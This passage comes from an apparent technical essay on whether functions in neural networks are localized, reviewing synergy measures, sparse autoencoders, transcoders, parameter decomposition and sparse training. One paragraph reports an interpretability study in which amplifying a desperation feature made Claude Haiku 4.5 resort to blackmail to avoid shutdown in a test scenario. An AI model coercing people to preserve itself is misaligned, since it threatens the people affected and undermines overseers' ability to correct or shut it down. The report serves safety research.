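Two heads could score highly without carrying any joint information about the problem the model is solving. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues measured the size of each head's output, not its content, and a head that copies "Mary" may produce a vector of the same length as a head that copies "John". The target was also the size of the heads' own outputs at the next token, not the model's answer. The researchers acknowledge that using the size of an output is a simplification.

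The ranking is also relative, because subtracting one rank from another will place some heads at the synergistic end even if every head in the model has more redundancy than synergy. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues give Williams and Beer's definition of redundancy in their methods, so some of what they count as synergy could be separate information in separate heads, as with the two coin tosses.

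The ablations don't resolve the problem with the correlations. Disturbing the "most synergistic" heads mostly means disturbing middle layers, which might be important for mathematics for some reason unrelated to synergy. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues drew their random heads from the whole model, while Gong and colleagues matched their comparison heads for depth. A comparison with less synergistic heads from the same layers would show whether synergy matters beyond depth.

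Zhang and colleagues studied content, but not what pairs of heads hold jointly. They wrote sequences such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil", which share the pattern ABBA but no words. They trained a classifier on one vocabulary to recognise such patterns from what a layer adds to the stream, then tested it on the other. It worked best in the middle layers, where it was also harder to recover which word the model had just read. This suggests that the middle layers represent abstract patterns, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't identified the algorithm.

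Both studies cover only pairs of heads. Bouchaffra (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, tried groups of three and reported redundancy in every group, but the evidence is weak. The result relies on entropy estimates from 500 examples, which can't exceed ln 500, about 6.215. The estimated shared information between pairs of heads in BERT was almost exactly that value. The method would give the same value for any two heads that each produced a different output for every example, even if the heads were unrelated.

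Even if later work confirms the synergistic core, it's an odd result to cite for holism, because Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues coarsely localized it. They identified particular heads in particular layers and predicted what would happen if they disturbed or trained those heads. They present their approach as a complement to circuit research, and propose measuring synergy at individual tokens to show other researchers where to look for computations that involve several components.

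### A criterion for emergence

Riedl and Rosas (October 2026) argue in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that researchers should use such measures to decide when a system counts as emergent. Rosas also co-wrote the synergistic core study. They complain that researchers use "synergy" and "emergence" for interactions between attention heads, for teams of AI agents that outperform single agents, and for people who do better with AI assistance. Without a shared criterion, they argue, nobody can compare these claims or show that one is wrong. They propose calling a system's behaviour emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about outcomes relevant to its task.

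One of their tests asks whether some property of the whole system, V, predicts its own future better than the parts do:

Ψ = I(V now; V later) − Σ I(Xₖ now; V later)

The sum covers every part Xₖ. For example, suppose the parts are two bits that, at each step, randomly either both flip or both stay the same. Each bit is unpredictable, but their exclusive-or never changes. If V is the exclusive-or, it has one bit of information about its own future and neither part alone has any, so Ψ is 1. If V is instead a single bit that never changes, and the parts are three copies of it, each copy predicts V perfectly, so Ψ is 1 − 3, or −2. A positive value is evidence of synergy, but a negative value is inconclusive, because the formula subtracts redundant information once for every part that has it.

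The proposal would make claims of emergence easier to test. By its standard, the synergistic core does not show that a model's answers are emergent, because the sizes of heads' outputs are not task outcomes. Riedl and Rosas concede that the theory doesn't determine what to count as a part, which target to choose, what timescale to measure over, or how to define redundancy. A behaviour could therefore be emergent relative to one list of parts but not another.

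Riedl and Rosas list the failure of "modular interpretability" among the observable signs of synergistic information, which sounds like an empirical version of holism. But in their guidelines they warn that a decomposition of information describes a system's behaviour and not its mechanism, and they recommend ablations to support claims about the mechanism.

### Exclusive-or has a mechanism

The distinction between behaviour and mechanism matters because exclusive-or, the purest case of synergy, is easy to explain by parts. An engineer can build it from an OR unit, which outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, and an AND unit, which outputs 1 only if both are. A third unit subtracts the second result from the first:

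| Inputs | OR | AND | Output (OR − AND) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Neither input alone carries any information about the output. The OR and AND units each carry only 0.31 bits, too little to determine the output. Yet each unit's function can be stated in one clause, and the explanation predicts the effects of interventions. For instance, fixing the AND unit at 0 will make the device go wrong only when both inputs are 1. The synergy is organizational emergence in Povich and Craver's sense, which every mechanism has.

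Exclusive-or is addition with a modulus of 2. Yip and colleagues studied a trained network that adds with a modulus of 59. Its two input numbers together determine the answer, but either one alone gives no information about it, as with exclusive-or. All 5.9 bits of information about the answer are therefore synergistic, and this is the network whose MLP layer the researchers explained almost completely.

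Synergy in a system's behaviour does not imply that its mechanism involves many parts at once, either. *Disentangling high-order mechanisms and high-order behaviours in complex systems* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2022) describes three magnets, each of which tends to point the opposite way from the other two. Each magnet has only two possible directions, so at least two must always agree. If all three never agree and the six remaining arrangements are equally likely, the total dependence among the magnets is 0.42 bits, but the dependences between the three pairs add up to only 0.25 bits. The extra dependence involves all three magnets together, although every force acts between just two.

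### When the synergy involves many components

Holists can reply that small gates are a poor guide to large systems. Suppose an answer depends on whether the number of 1s among 100 bits is odd or even. An observer who sees only 99 of the bits learns nothing about the answer. A researcher who measured every pair, triple and group of 50 would find no sign that the bits were related to the answer. For an arbitrary function of 100 bits, the only complete description may be a table with 2¹⁰⁰ rows.

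Liardi, Rosas and colleagues (2026) support this reply mathematically in *Statistical Dark Matter*. They generated random systems and measured the balance between redundancy and synergy in each. As the number of variables grew, synergy came to dominate in almost all of them. With eight variables, they had to draw more than 1,000 systems from one standard family to find one in which redundancy dominated. They then fitted models with only pairwise interactions to random systems. The models matched the averages and correlations to within about 1% but consistently underestimated the synergy, and the error grew with the number of variables. A model can therefore fit pairwise statistics well and still miss most of the joint structure.

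Some evidence of this comes from nature. Pérez-Reche describes research on the retina in which a pairwise model was good enough for groups of about ten neurons, but later studies found that such models fail for larger populations.

The reply is better evidence that such functions are hard to discover than that they cannot be explained. A simple chain of 99 exclusive-or gates can compute whether 100 bits contain an odd or even number of 1s. Each gate combines the running result with one more bit. Anyone who can observe the intermediate results can work out the chain one gate at a time, even though statistics on the original bits would reveal nothing. Researchers can also observe every intermediate result in a neural network.

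Intermediate steps don't always help this much. Pérez-Reche gives the example of a logic puzzle whose conditions each involve *k* yes-or-no variables. One can always rewrite the puzzle with extra variables so that each condition involves only three, but no efficient general method can reduce three to two unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Most functions of 100 bits also have no short chain of gates, because there are far more functions than short chains.

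A language model can't compute most of those functions either, since its layers are a chain of limited length. It could still contain a great deal of synergy that has no description much shorter than the model itself, but whether real networks do is an open question. Liardi and colleagues studied random systems and don't know whether real ones are as synergistic. They point out that evolution may favour redundancy because it protects against errors. Riedl and Rosas argue that training also tends to find redundant solutions first, because adjusting any one weight hardly improves the score when an answer depends on an exact combination of many parts. Pairwise measurements of output sizes can't show how much synergy among many components remains at the end of training.

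## Whether a shared function becomes local when the units are redrawn

Defenders of interpretability can reply that many functions look distributed only because researchers have used neurons and attention heads as units, when training may have produced a different division of the work. Similarly, if someone cut a newspaper into equal squares, most articles would run across several squares and most squares would hold pieces of several articles, even though the articles are separate.

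But everyone already knows what an article looks like, whereas researchers have to find a network's units without knowing what to expect. They also need a way to tell whether the units they find are parts of the network or only a convenient way to describe it.

### Three features in two neurons

The main reason to think that neurons are the wrong units is superposition. Suppose a layer has two neurons, but the network needs to represent three features, A, B and C. It can give each feature its own direction, at 120 degrees to the other two:

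| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| B | −0.97 | 0.26 |
| C | 0.26 | −0.97 |

If only A is present, with a strength of 1, both neurons have an activation of 0.71. A later layer can read the strength of A by multiplying each activation by the number in A's row and adding the results, which gives 1 (apart from rounding). The same calculation with the rows for B and C gives −0.5 each, although neither is present. These false readings are called *interference*. A ReLU removes them here by turning negative numbers into zero, which leaves the correct answer of 1, 0 and 0.

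If A and B are both present, the activations are −0.26 and 0.97, and the later layer reads each feature at half its true strength. If all three are present, they cancel out and the activations are zero, as if no features were present. So superposition works well only when features rarely occur together.

Each neuron in this layer responds to all three features. Setting neuron 1 to zero while A is present halves the reading for A and produces a false reading of 0.18 for B. So A is distributed over two neurons, and neuron 1 has several functions. But if the three directions are used as units instead of the neurons, each feature has exactly one unit.

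### Finding the directions

Researchers can train networks with fewer connections to make their parts easier to separate, but in an existing model they have to find the directions afterwards. The usual tool is a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network trained on another model's activations. It turns a vector of activations, x, into a long list of numbers, f₁, f₂ and so on, most of them zero. It then tries to rebuild x by adding up directions in those proportions:

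x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Training adjusts the numbers and the directions to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the error in rebuilding x. The second penalizes using many features at once, and λ sets its weight. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the largest values. In the example above, an ideal autoencoder would learn the three directions in the table and describe the activations 0.71 and 0.71 as one unit of A.

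This objective doesn't determine how fine the features should be. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes separately. Six features are enough to describe any coloured shape, using two at a time. A larger autoencoder could instead learn nine features, such as "red square", and use only one at a time. The penalty favours the nine, even if the model never combines colour with shape. Researchers call this *feature splitting*. Goodfire, an interpretability company, reports that larger autoencoders trained on the same model produce more and finer features rather than converging on a "true" decomposition.

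*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check an autoencoder's results against. The paper therefore tested four leading designs on artificial data, where the true features are known. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of those features, although they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. So an autoencoder can rebuild activations fairly well from directions that mostly don't match the true features.

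Features that are easy to label aren't conclusive evidence either. In the blog post *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, agarriga reports that Heap and colleagues found in 2025 that autoencoders with automatic labelling seemed to work as well on models with random weights as on trained ones. A model with random weights hasn't learned anything, so some of the apparent meaning must come from the text or from the method.

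### The negative results of 2025

Even if the features aren't the true units, they might still be useful. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported testing this by trying to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompts the detector had not seen in training. Sparse autoencoders did worse than *linear probes*, simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of a model's activations. Partly because of this result, the team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

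*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) came to a similar conclusion about several other tasks. Autoencoders at first seemed good at revealing misleading correlations and poor-quality data, but simpler methods did about as well. The researchers don't rule out that autoencoders are useful for other tasks.

These results count against sparse autoencoders, but they are weak evidence that functions have no local units. A linear probe also picks out a direction spread over many neurons, and its success shows that this one direction carries a good deal of information about harmful intent, which favors redrawing the units as directions. The autoencoder apparently failed to isolate that direction as well as the probe did. But a probe needs labelled examples of something researchers already know to look for, so it can't replace a method for discovering what a model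 represents.

### Feature graphs and what they leave out

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in a model, but not how the model computes one set of features from another. To study that computation, researchers use *transcoders*, which are trained to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. Each transcoder feature responds to one direction in the input and adds another to the output, so researchers can estimate how strongly it affects features in later layers. In a *cross-layer transcoder*, a feature can contribute directly to several later layers. Researchers can draw a graph for a given prompt, with the active features as points and their effects on one another as arrows.

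Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of preliminary results, illustrates why the arrows matter. When a model answers the question "What is the color of grass?", two of its active features look almost identical. Both respond to text about the colour green and promote words for green. Inhibiting one of them changes the answer from green to red, but inhibiting the other does not. This second feature mainly affects later features for the numerical colour codes used in web design. When the researchers asked for the code for green and inhibited the second feature, the model gave the code for blue.

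Anthropic then tested whether connections to later features help predict which feature matters. Claude Opus 4.7, a language model, ranked the candidates in ten groups of similar-looking features. A perfect ranking would score 0, and guessing would score 0.5. The model scored 0.446 with information on what activated each feature and which words the feature promoted. Its score improved to 0.355 when it also had information on which later features each candidate affected.

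The same method also helped in studying a harmful behaviour. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally refuses to take part in a test scenario where an AI assistant could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Of several features related to desperation, only one made the model resort to blackmail when amplified. That feature's connections led to features for acting on desperation, while the other features' connections led to features for discussing it.

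So context still matters with better units. Researchers could not tell what the two green features did until they looked at how the rest of the network used them, which is what holists would expect. But each feature had a role that researchers could state and test, as Burnston's contextual decomposition requires.

A feature graph also leaves out whatever the transcoders or autoencoders fail to reproduce. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment that replaced the activations of one layer of GPT-4 with the output of an autoencoder with 16 million features. GPT-4 then predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. If a function depends on what is missing, the graph will show only part of that function.

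The replacement may also work differently from the original. Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders to preserve a small model's final output, then replaced all of its MLP layers with them. When each transcoder received the original model's activations, as it had in training, the model's loss rose by as little as 0.18. When each received activations that already contained the errors of earlier transcoders, the loss rose by about 3, which more than doubled it. Accurate copies of the layers would have done well in both cases. These transcoders produced the right output in some other way, so a graph of their features would partly describe the replacement rather than the model.

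Some researchers also doubt that all of a network's computation uses features. A network that plays chess must follow the rule for moving a knight, but it doesn't need a direction that represents the rule, because many small circuits could together produce only legal moves. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called such knowledge *tacit*, and argued that explicit representations have to depend on it, since otherwise a system would need further representations of how to use the ones it has.

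In Yip and colleagues' modular addition network, for example, directions represent points on a circle, and features of this kind could describe the MLP layer's inputs and outputs. No direction represents the step in between, in which the neurons double an angle. The explanation of that step came from the weights.

### Splitting the weights

*Parameter decomposition* therefore looks for units in the weights. In the example with three features, each row of the table shows how strongly one feature drives each neuron, so the table is also a set of weights. We can split it into three tables that add up to the original, each with one row kept and the others set to zero. When only feature A is present, the network needs only the table that keeps A's row.

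Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, turned this idea into a method for finding the components automatically. They train a set of components to have three properties:

- *Faithful*: the components add up to the network's original weights. Training reduces the average squared difference between the two. This is stricter than the faithfulness of a circuit, because networks with different weights can behave in the same way.
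- *Minimal*: the network needs as few components as possible for any one input. The method estimates how much each component affects the output, runs the network with only the most important ones, and trains them to reproduce the original output.
- *Simple*: each component does as little as possible. The method penalises components that use many directions or many layers. Without this condition, the whole network could count as a single component.

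Braun and colleagues tested the method on small networks whose tasks they had designed, so they knew what the components should be. The first was a slightly larger version of the example, with five features in two dimensions. The method found one component for each feature, and the components' directions were almost exactly right, though their weights were about 11% too small. It also worked with 40 features in ten dimensions. Standard ways of splitting a matrix can't do this, because they never find more components than the matrix has dimensions.

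The second network had to calculate 100 simple functions, one for each of its inputs, with only 50 neurons. It used several neurons for each function and reused the same neurons for many functions. The method again found a component for each function. To check these components, the researchers removed half of them at random. The output hardly changed if they kept the components for the inputs in use, but the error rose sharply if they removed those too.

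In the third network, the 50 neurons were divided between two layers, and the method found components that extended across both. More of the components combined two functions than with one layer. Still, most of the functions became local when the researchers changed the units, although they were distributed over many neurons and, in one case, over two layers.

### A language model in 10,000 pieces

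The original method needed too much computation for language models. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) reduced the computation by using smaller units, called subcomponents. Each subcomponent belongs to one weight matrix, responds to one direction in the input and adds another direction to the output. The method also used a separate network, trained to estimate which subcomponents matter for each input. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) adapted this to text, where a subcomponent may matter for one occurrence of a word but not another. In "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", for instance, the second "bank" probably matters more to what follows.

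Bushnaq and colleagues then decomposed all of a small language model, with four layers and 67 million parameters, except the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and vectors to logits. The decomposition had about 10,000 subcomponents in use, and an average of 205 of them mattered at any one position in a text. For comparison, the model has 12,288 MLP neurons and 24 attention heads.

One of their results concerns previous-token heads, which perform the first of two steps in an induction circuit. An attention head's attention to each earlier position is calculated by comparing a *query* from the current position with a *key* from the earlier one. In the model's second layer, one head attends mostly to the previous token, but several others do so to a lesser extent. A researcher who used heads as units would describe them as sharing the function unequally.

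The decomposition assigned the function to one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent, each spanning several heads. When the researchers ablated the query subcomponent, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that normally attended there strongly. Ablating other query subcomponents made no noticeable difference.

This localizes the choice of where to attend, but not what the heads copy from there. The researchers compared the parts of the stream that the heads read from and add to, and found little overlap in most cases. This is weak evidence that different heads carry different information from the previous token. Choosing where to attend may therefore belong to a single pair of subcomponents, while the copying remains divided among the heads.

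Subcomponents can also depend on one another. Another query subcomponent responds strongly to most forms of "is" and similar verbs, but it usually affects the output only after words like "it" or "there", because those words produce the keys it matches. It sometimes matches an unrelated "it" from an earlier sentence. Its role is clear, but any description of that role has to include the keys.

### Six subcomponents or 150

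How local a function looks also depends on how strictly researchers test the units. Given the words "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the smallest set of subcomponents that preserved this prediction and found that six were enough. Four of them carry information from "princess" to the next position, indicating that the subject is female. The other two respond to the verb "lost" and promote pronouns. With only these six, the probability of "her" rose to 0.895.

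This localization is less successful than it looks. The six subcomponents can produce the right answer, but they can't outweigh the parts of the model that make other words more likely. The researchers used an optimisation procedure to search for the most damaging way of partly switching on the subcomponents they had left out, and with these additions the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005.

When the researchers required the prediction to survive such attacks, they needed 150 subcomponents, and an attack still lowered the probability to 0.443. They traced only the main pathways through this larger set. Many of the subcomponents seem to have a regular role, since 95 of them also appear at the same positions in the set for "The prince lost his crown".

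Both descriptions are useful. The smaller one identifies what is enough to produce "her", and it also works for "The lady lost her crown". The larger one comes closer to including everything that makes the prediction reliable in the full model. Researchers who call a function local should therefore say whether they mean that a small set of components is enough to produce the behavior, or that the set includes everything that makes it reliable.

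### Units that fit by construction

Researchers can always make a function local if they can choose any units. In every transformer, for example, the logit for "Rome" depends on how far the final vector extends along one direction, so the function of predicting "Rome" is local to that direction. This is true even of an untrained transformer, so it doesn't explain what the model has learned.

The same trick works with weights. Bushnaq and colleagues imagine a decomposition with a separate component for every input in a dataset. Each component produces the right output for its own input, and the researcher declares it unimportant for all the others. A final component makes the components sum to the original weights. This decomposition reproduces the network's output perfectly and needs only one component at a time, but it is just a list of answers that someone could write without looking inside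 the network.

To rule out such lists, Bushnaq and colleagues require that the output stay the same when researchers switch any combination of the supposedly unimportant components on or off, fully or in part. The list of answers fails this test because switching on the components for other inputs would disrupt the output. The test also lets researchers combine explanations. If one set of components explains the output on one input and another set explains it on a second, both sets together should give the right output on both.

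So far, the decomposition of the language model passes this test only in part. The researchers measured how much an attack changed the model's predictions, on a scale where 0 means no change. An attack with 20 rounds of optimisation produced a change of 0.83, but one with 160 rounds produced a change of 25. They argue that complete resistance is too strict a requirement, because an attacker can combine many tiny effects that never matter in practice, but they don't know how much resistance is enough. Even without an attack, the decomposition loses accuracy. With only the important subcomponents, the model predicts text about as well as it did after 8 to 12% of its training.

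Another test is whether the units stay the same when researchers change the method's settings. When Bushnaq and colleagues allowed up to eight times as many subcomponents, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (they counted slightly differently here). The number of transcoder features grew roughly in line with the number allowed. The stable count of subcomponents is good evidence that the method doesn't keep splitting its units just because more are allowed.

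The subcomponents were much less stable when the researchers repeated the process from different random starting points. They matched each subcomponent with the most similar one from another run and scored the similarity on a scale where 1 means that the two point in the same direction. The average was about 0.5 for the directions that subcomponents respond to or add, and 0.28 for whole subcomponents. Transcoders trained in the usual way scored between 0.6 and 0.8. The researchers suspect that a network may have many equally good decompositions, much as one behaviour may have several equally good circuits. If so, it would be wrong to call any one set of subcomponents *the* parts of the network, although each set could still support correct predictions.

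The method also relies on different inputs using different parts of the weights. In an online discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, one of the researchers accepted that the method would have trouble separating several circuits that are all active on every token. A holist could say that these cases matter most.

New units are more than a new description if they let researchers do something that renaming the parts would not. Bushnaq and colleagues found a subcomponent that is active at the beginning of emoticons such as ":)". They changed the direction it adds so that it would promote the letter "o", and the model began to complete emoticons as surprised faces. They chose an easy case, and ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples did the same thing with fewer side effects. But they worked out the edit from the subcomponent's role, without training on any examples, and it worked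 as they predicted. A component from the list of answers would not have allowed this, because it would have worked on only one input.

### Whether a direction is a component

Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer *representation engineering*, which also uses units spread over many neurons, but they present it as an alternative to mechanistic interpretability. A common method is to run a model on pairs of contrasting prompts, such as honest and dishonest statements, and average the differences between its activations to get a direction. Researchers can measure how far the model's activations point in that direction, or add the direction to the activations to change what the model does. Hendrycks and Hiscott report that such methods have made models more honest and harder to attack, and have removed dangerous knowledge from them.

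Whether this is really an alternative depends partly on what counts as a component. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) uses the word mainly for neurons and attention heads, which researchers can find by looking at the network itself. To find most other directions, they need an extra tool, such as a classifier or an autoencoder. But the paper also treats directions as possible causes of a model's behaviour, and researchers can test this by intervening on them, so in a broader sense a direction can be a component too.

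Even two neurons have infinitely many directions, so a direction is a useful component only if the network uses it. In the example with three features, later layers use only the directions for A, B and C. A researcher could measure the activations along another direction, and the result might correlate with something interesting, but the network would make no separate use of it. So a probe that detects harmful intent doesn't by itself show that the model uses the direction the probe has found. To test this, researchers have to change the activations along that direction and see whether the behaviour changes as they expect, as Anthropic did with the two green features.

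Representation engineers often make such changes to test whether a part of the network has the function they assigned to it. This is localization, even though the part is spread across neurons. More specifically, it is *direct* localization, which has the usual weakness of not explaining how the network calculates something like honesty or which later parts use the result.

Hendrycks and Hiscott could reply that people who want a safer model don't need to know this, and sometimes that may be true. But interference can make the effects of adding a direction hard to predict. In the two-neuron example, adding one unit of A while B is present halves the reading for B. A researcher who knew only the direction for A would have no reason to expect this.

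## Whether training and architecture can concentrate a function

Researchers can find local functions in a finished network by choosing better units. They can also build or train a network so that fewer components share each function. If they can do this without making the network much less capable, then functions in ordinary networks are distributed because of how people make those networks, not because capable networks have to work that way.

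### Transformers with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to train language models with simpler circuits. They trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After each training step they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, and they kept fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few dimensions of the residual stream, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

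Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which a model has to choose between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it, using very small components such as single neurons and single dimensions that a layer reads or writes. They gave each component a switch and optimised the switches to keep the task loss low with as few components as possible, mean-ablating those that were switched off.

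At any given level of performance, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a *dense* model, which has no restriction on its weights. The two models predicted Python code equally well. Ablating only the circuits severely harmed performance, so they were necessary as well as sufficient for the tasks.

The circuit for closing a string has 12 components and nine connections. It works in two steps:

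1. In the earliest MLP layer, a "detector" neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. A "classifier" neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. When the string has to close, a head in a later layer uses the detector's output to find the opening mark. It copies the classifier's output from there, which raises the logit of the matching mark.

Even in this model, no component closes a string by itself. The function is distributed over a few components, and each one's role can be described in a sentence. Some of them also respond to other things elsewhere in Python code.

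Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head spreads its attention evenly over the preceding text, so its output is the average of a signal that marks opening brackets. A later head makes two closing brackets more likely if this average is high enough.

An average is an unreliable way to count. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give only 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10. Gao and colleagues therefore expected the model to close long nested lists with only one bracket, and it did, even without pruning. They also made it close a simple list with two brackets by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before the list. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake on long lists.

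These predictions support the explanation more strongly than the circuit's small size does. But the explanation is simplified and leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 MLP neurons that the researchers also found in the circuit.

### Whether pruning finds the model's own circuit

A search through thousands of components may find a small set that does a task in a way the full model doesn't. Drori (2026) trained similar models on children's stories and tested for this in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*. Sparse models again usually had smaller circuits than dense ones, but the circuits often didn't match how the full model worked.

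In one test, Drori invented a nonsense task in which the model had to continue with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 components that did this with over 95% accuracy, although there was no reason for the model to have learned the task. A sensible version of the task, using "he" and "she" instead, needed about 10 components.

In another test, the right pronoun had to match the first of two names. The prompts that Drori used for pruning always paired a male name with a female one, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name. Many of the pruned circuits did that, and failed when both names had the same gender. The full model got 81% of the same-gender prompts right, so it must have been using a different method.

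Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed but does not conclude the same about sparse training. Drori also used zero ablation, which gave smaller circuits than OpenAI's mean ablation but may have made them less faithful. Still, the results are a good reason to trust the bracket circuit more than circuits tested only by pruning.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set one weight at a time to zero, without any pruning, and recorded where in a text this changed the model's predictions. A language model then wrote a short rule for where the weight matters, such as "after a verb of speaking". A rule passed if, on new text, restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the damage and restoring it everywhere else undid no more than 25%.

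About 15% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model had a reliable rule for when they matter. In a pair of models with the same architecture, 9.6% had such a rule in the sparse model and 1.5% in the dense one. Sparse training therefore makes individual weights easier to describe, despite the problems with the pruning. But most of the nonzero weights still had no reliable rule, and a rule for when a weight matters doesn't explain what it contributes.

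### What sparsity costs

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability. Some of this extra computation may be avoidable, since many neurons stop working during training and the software doesn't fully exploit the weights that are zero. But the researchers doubt that sparse models will ever be as efficient as dense ones.

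Gao and colleagues also had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still lists both the cost and the size limit as problems. On harder tasks, the sparse models still spread some concepts over several components. Gao and colleagues accept that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that no simple description can capture, which is close to what holists believe.

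Limiting how many neurons can be active at once may take fewer resources than limiting the connections between them. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories. Each MLP layer had 8,192 neurons, of which only the eight most active could contribute at any position. They had a language model describe a neuron from the texts that activated it most, then use the description to guess whether the neuron would be active on other texts. The guesses were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for a dense model that predicted text equally well and 67% for a dense model with as many neurons.

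Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models and estimated that a model limited to eight active neurons per layer needs layers about 2.3 times as wide to match one limited to 64. Nobody knows whether this holds for large models, and the method does not simplify attention.

Given these costs, holists can reasonably reply that developers who want the most capable model for their money will tend to get a distributed one, because superposition lets a network represent more with the same number of neurons. The sparse models show that some functions don't have to be widely distributed, but they don't show that a leading language model could affordably avoid distribution.

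### Pythia and Qwen2.5

Some architectures might concentrate functions without anyone intending it. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) compared two families of open language models, Pythia and Qwen2.5. In Pythia, each attention head has its own queries, keys and values. The queries and keys determine where the head attends, and the values are what it copies. In Qwen2.5, several heads share one set of keys and values to save memory, an arrangement called *grouped-query attention*.

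Venkatesh removed heads in order of importance until performance on a task had fallen by 80%. These are the numbers of removals needed:

| Task | Pythia 160M | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 6.9B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the right name | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Induction | over 20 | 22 | 28 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Facts that every model in the family knows | 135 | 50 | 93 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
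| Facts that the particular model knows | 135 | 36 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two models closest in size are Pythia, with 1.4 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5, with 1.5 billion. Pythia needed 22 removals for induction and Qwen2.5 needed six. For the shared facts, Pythia needed 50 and Qwen2.5 needed one. Venkatesh concludes that attention type predicts how concentrated a circuit is better than model size does. If so, many leading models may be easier to study than researchers expect, because they share keys and values between heads like Qwen2.5.

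The evidence for this conclusion is much weaker than the largest differences suggest. The name-finding task, which Wang and colleagues studied in GPT-2, shows only a small difference between the families. The largest Pythia model needed only four removals for the facts it could recall. The smallest couldn't do induction even before any removals, so its figure for that task means little.

The two families also differ in their training data, their training methods and the way they divide text into tokens. Venkatesh used different prompts for recalling facts, giving Pythia sentences to complete and Qwen2.5 questions to answer. Any of these could contribute to the difference. Venkatesh acknowledges that separating them would require models that differ only in their type of attention.

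The removals may not be equivalent either. Venkatesh points out that ablating one shared set of keys and values disrupts every head that uses it. The Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters has 12 heads per layer and two shared sets, so removing one set affects six heads. Six removals could affect up to 36 heads, more than the 22 removed from Pythia. The difference for shared facts is too large to explain this way.

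The method of choosing heads matters too. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) selected heads by where they attend and found that about six accounted for induction in a one-billion-parameter Pythia model. However, that model got only 4% of the test sequences right before the ablation.

Venkatesh's results for the smallest Qwen2.5 model are inconsistent. The results table gives one removal for recalling facts, but part of the text gives eight. Venkatesh argues that recall suddenly collapses to a single bottleneck somewhere between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, but if all three models need one removal, this measure shows no such change. Removing attention in layer 0, the first layer, does affect the models differently, lowering accuracy by 36% in the smallest model and 97% in the next one. But Venkatesh describes these figures in one place as the effect of removing one shared set, and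 in another as the effect of removing every head in the layer.

The most serious problem is that, in the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the most important head for finding names and for recalling facts is in layer 0. All later layers depend on that layer's output, so without the head the model may be unable to process the prompt properly. Venkatesh found that removing heads from other layers did little or no harm, which shows that layer 0 is unusually important, but not that the model recalls facts there. Testing that would require checking whether the same removal also ruins unrelated abilities, such as grammar.

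Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, made this kind of comparison for six tasks in five other models. They identified circuits made of attention heads and whole MLP layers, then tested each task after ablating its own circuit and after ablating the circuits for other tasks. Ablating a task's own circuit hurt performance more, by only 0.7 percentage points with one method of finding circuits and by 5.4 points with another. A component can therefore seem essential to a task because the model needs it for nearly everything.

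When Li and Subramani used individual neurons as components, the circuits were much more specific to their tasks but varied between examples. Only about 4% of the neurons that mattered for a typical example also mattered for at least half of the other examples of the same task. Disrupting a task by removing a few components is therefore poor evidence that the function is local, unless those components are specific to the task and play the same role across examples.

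### Choosing where a network learns something

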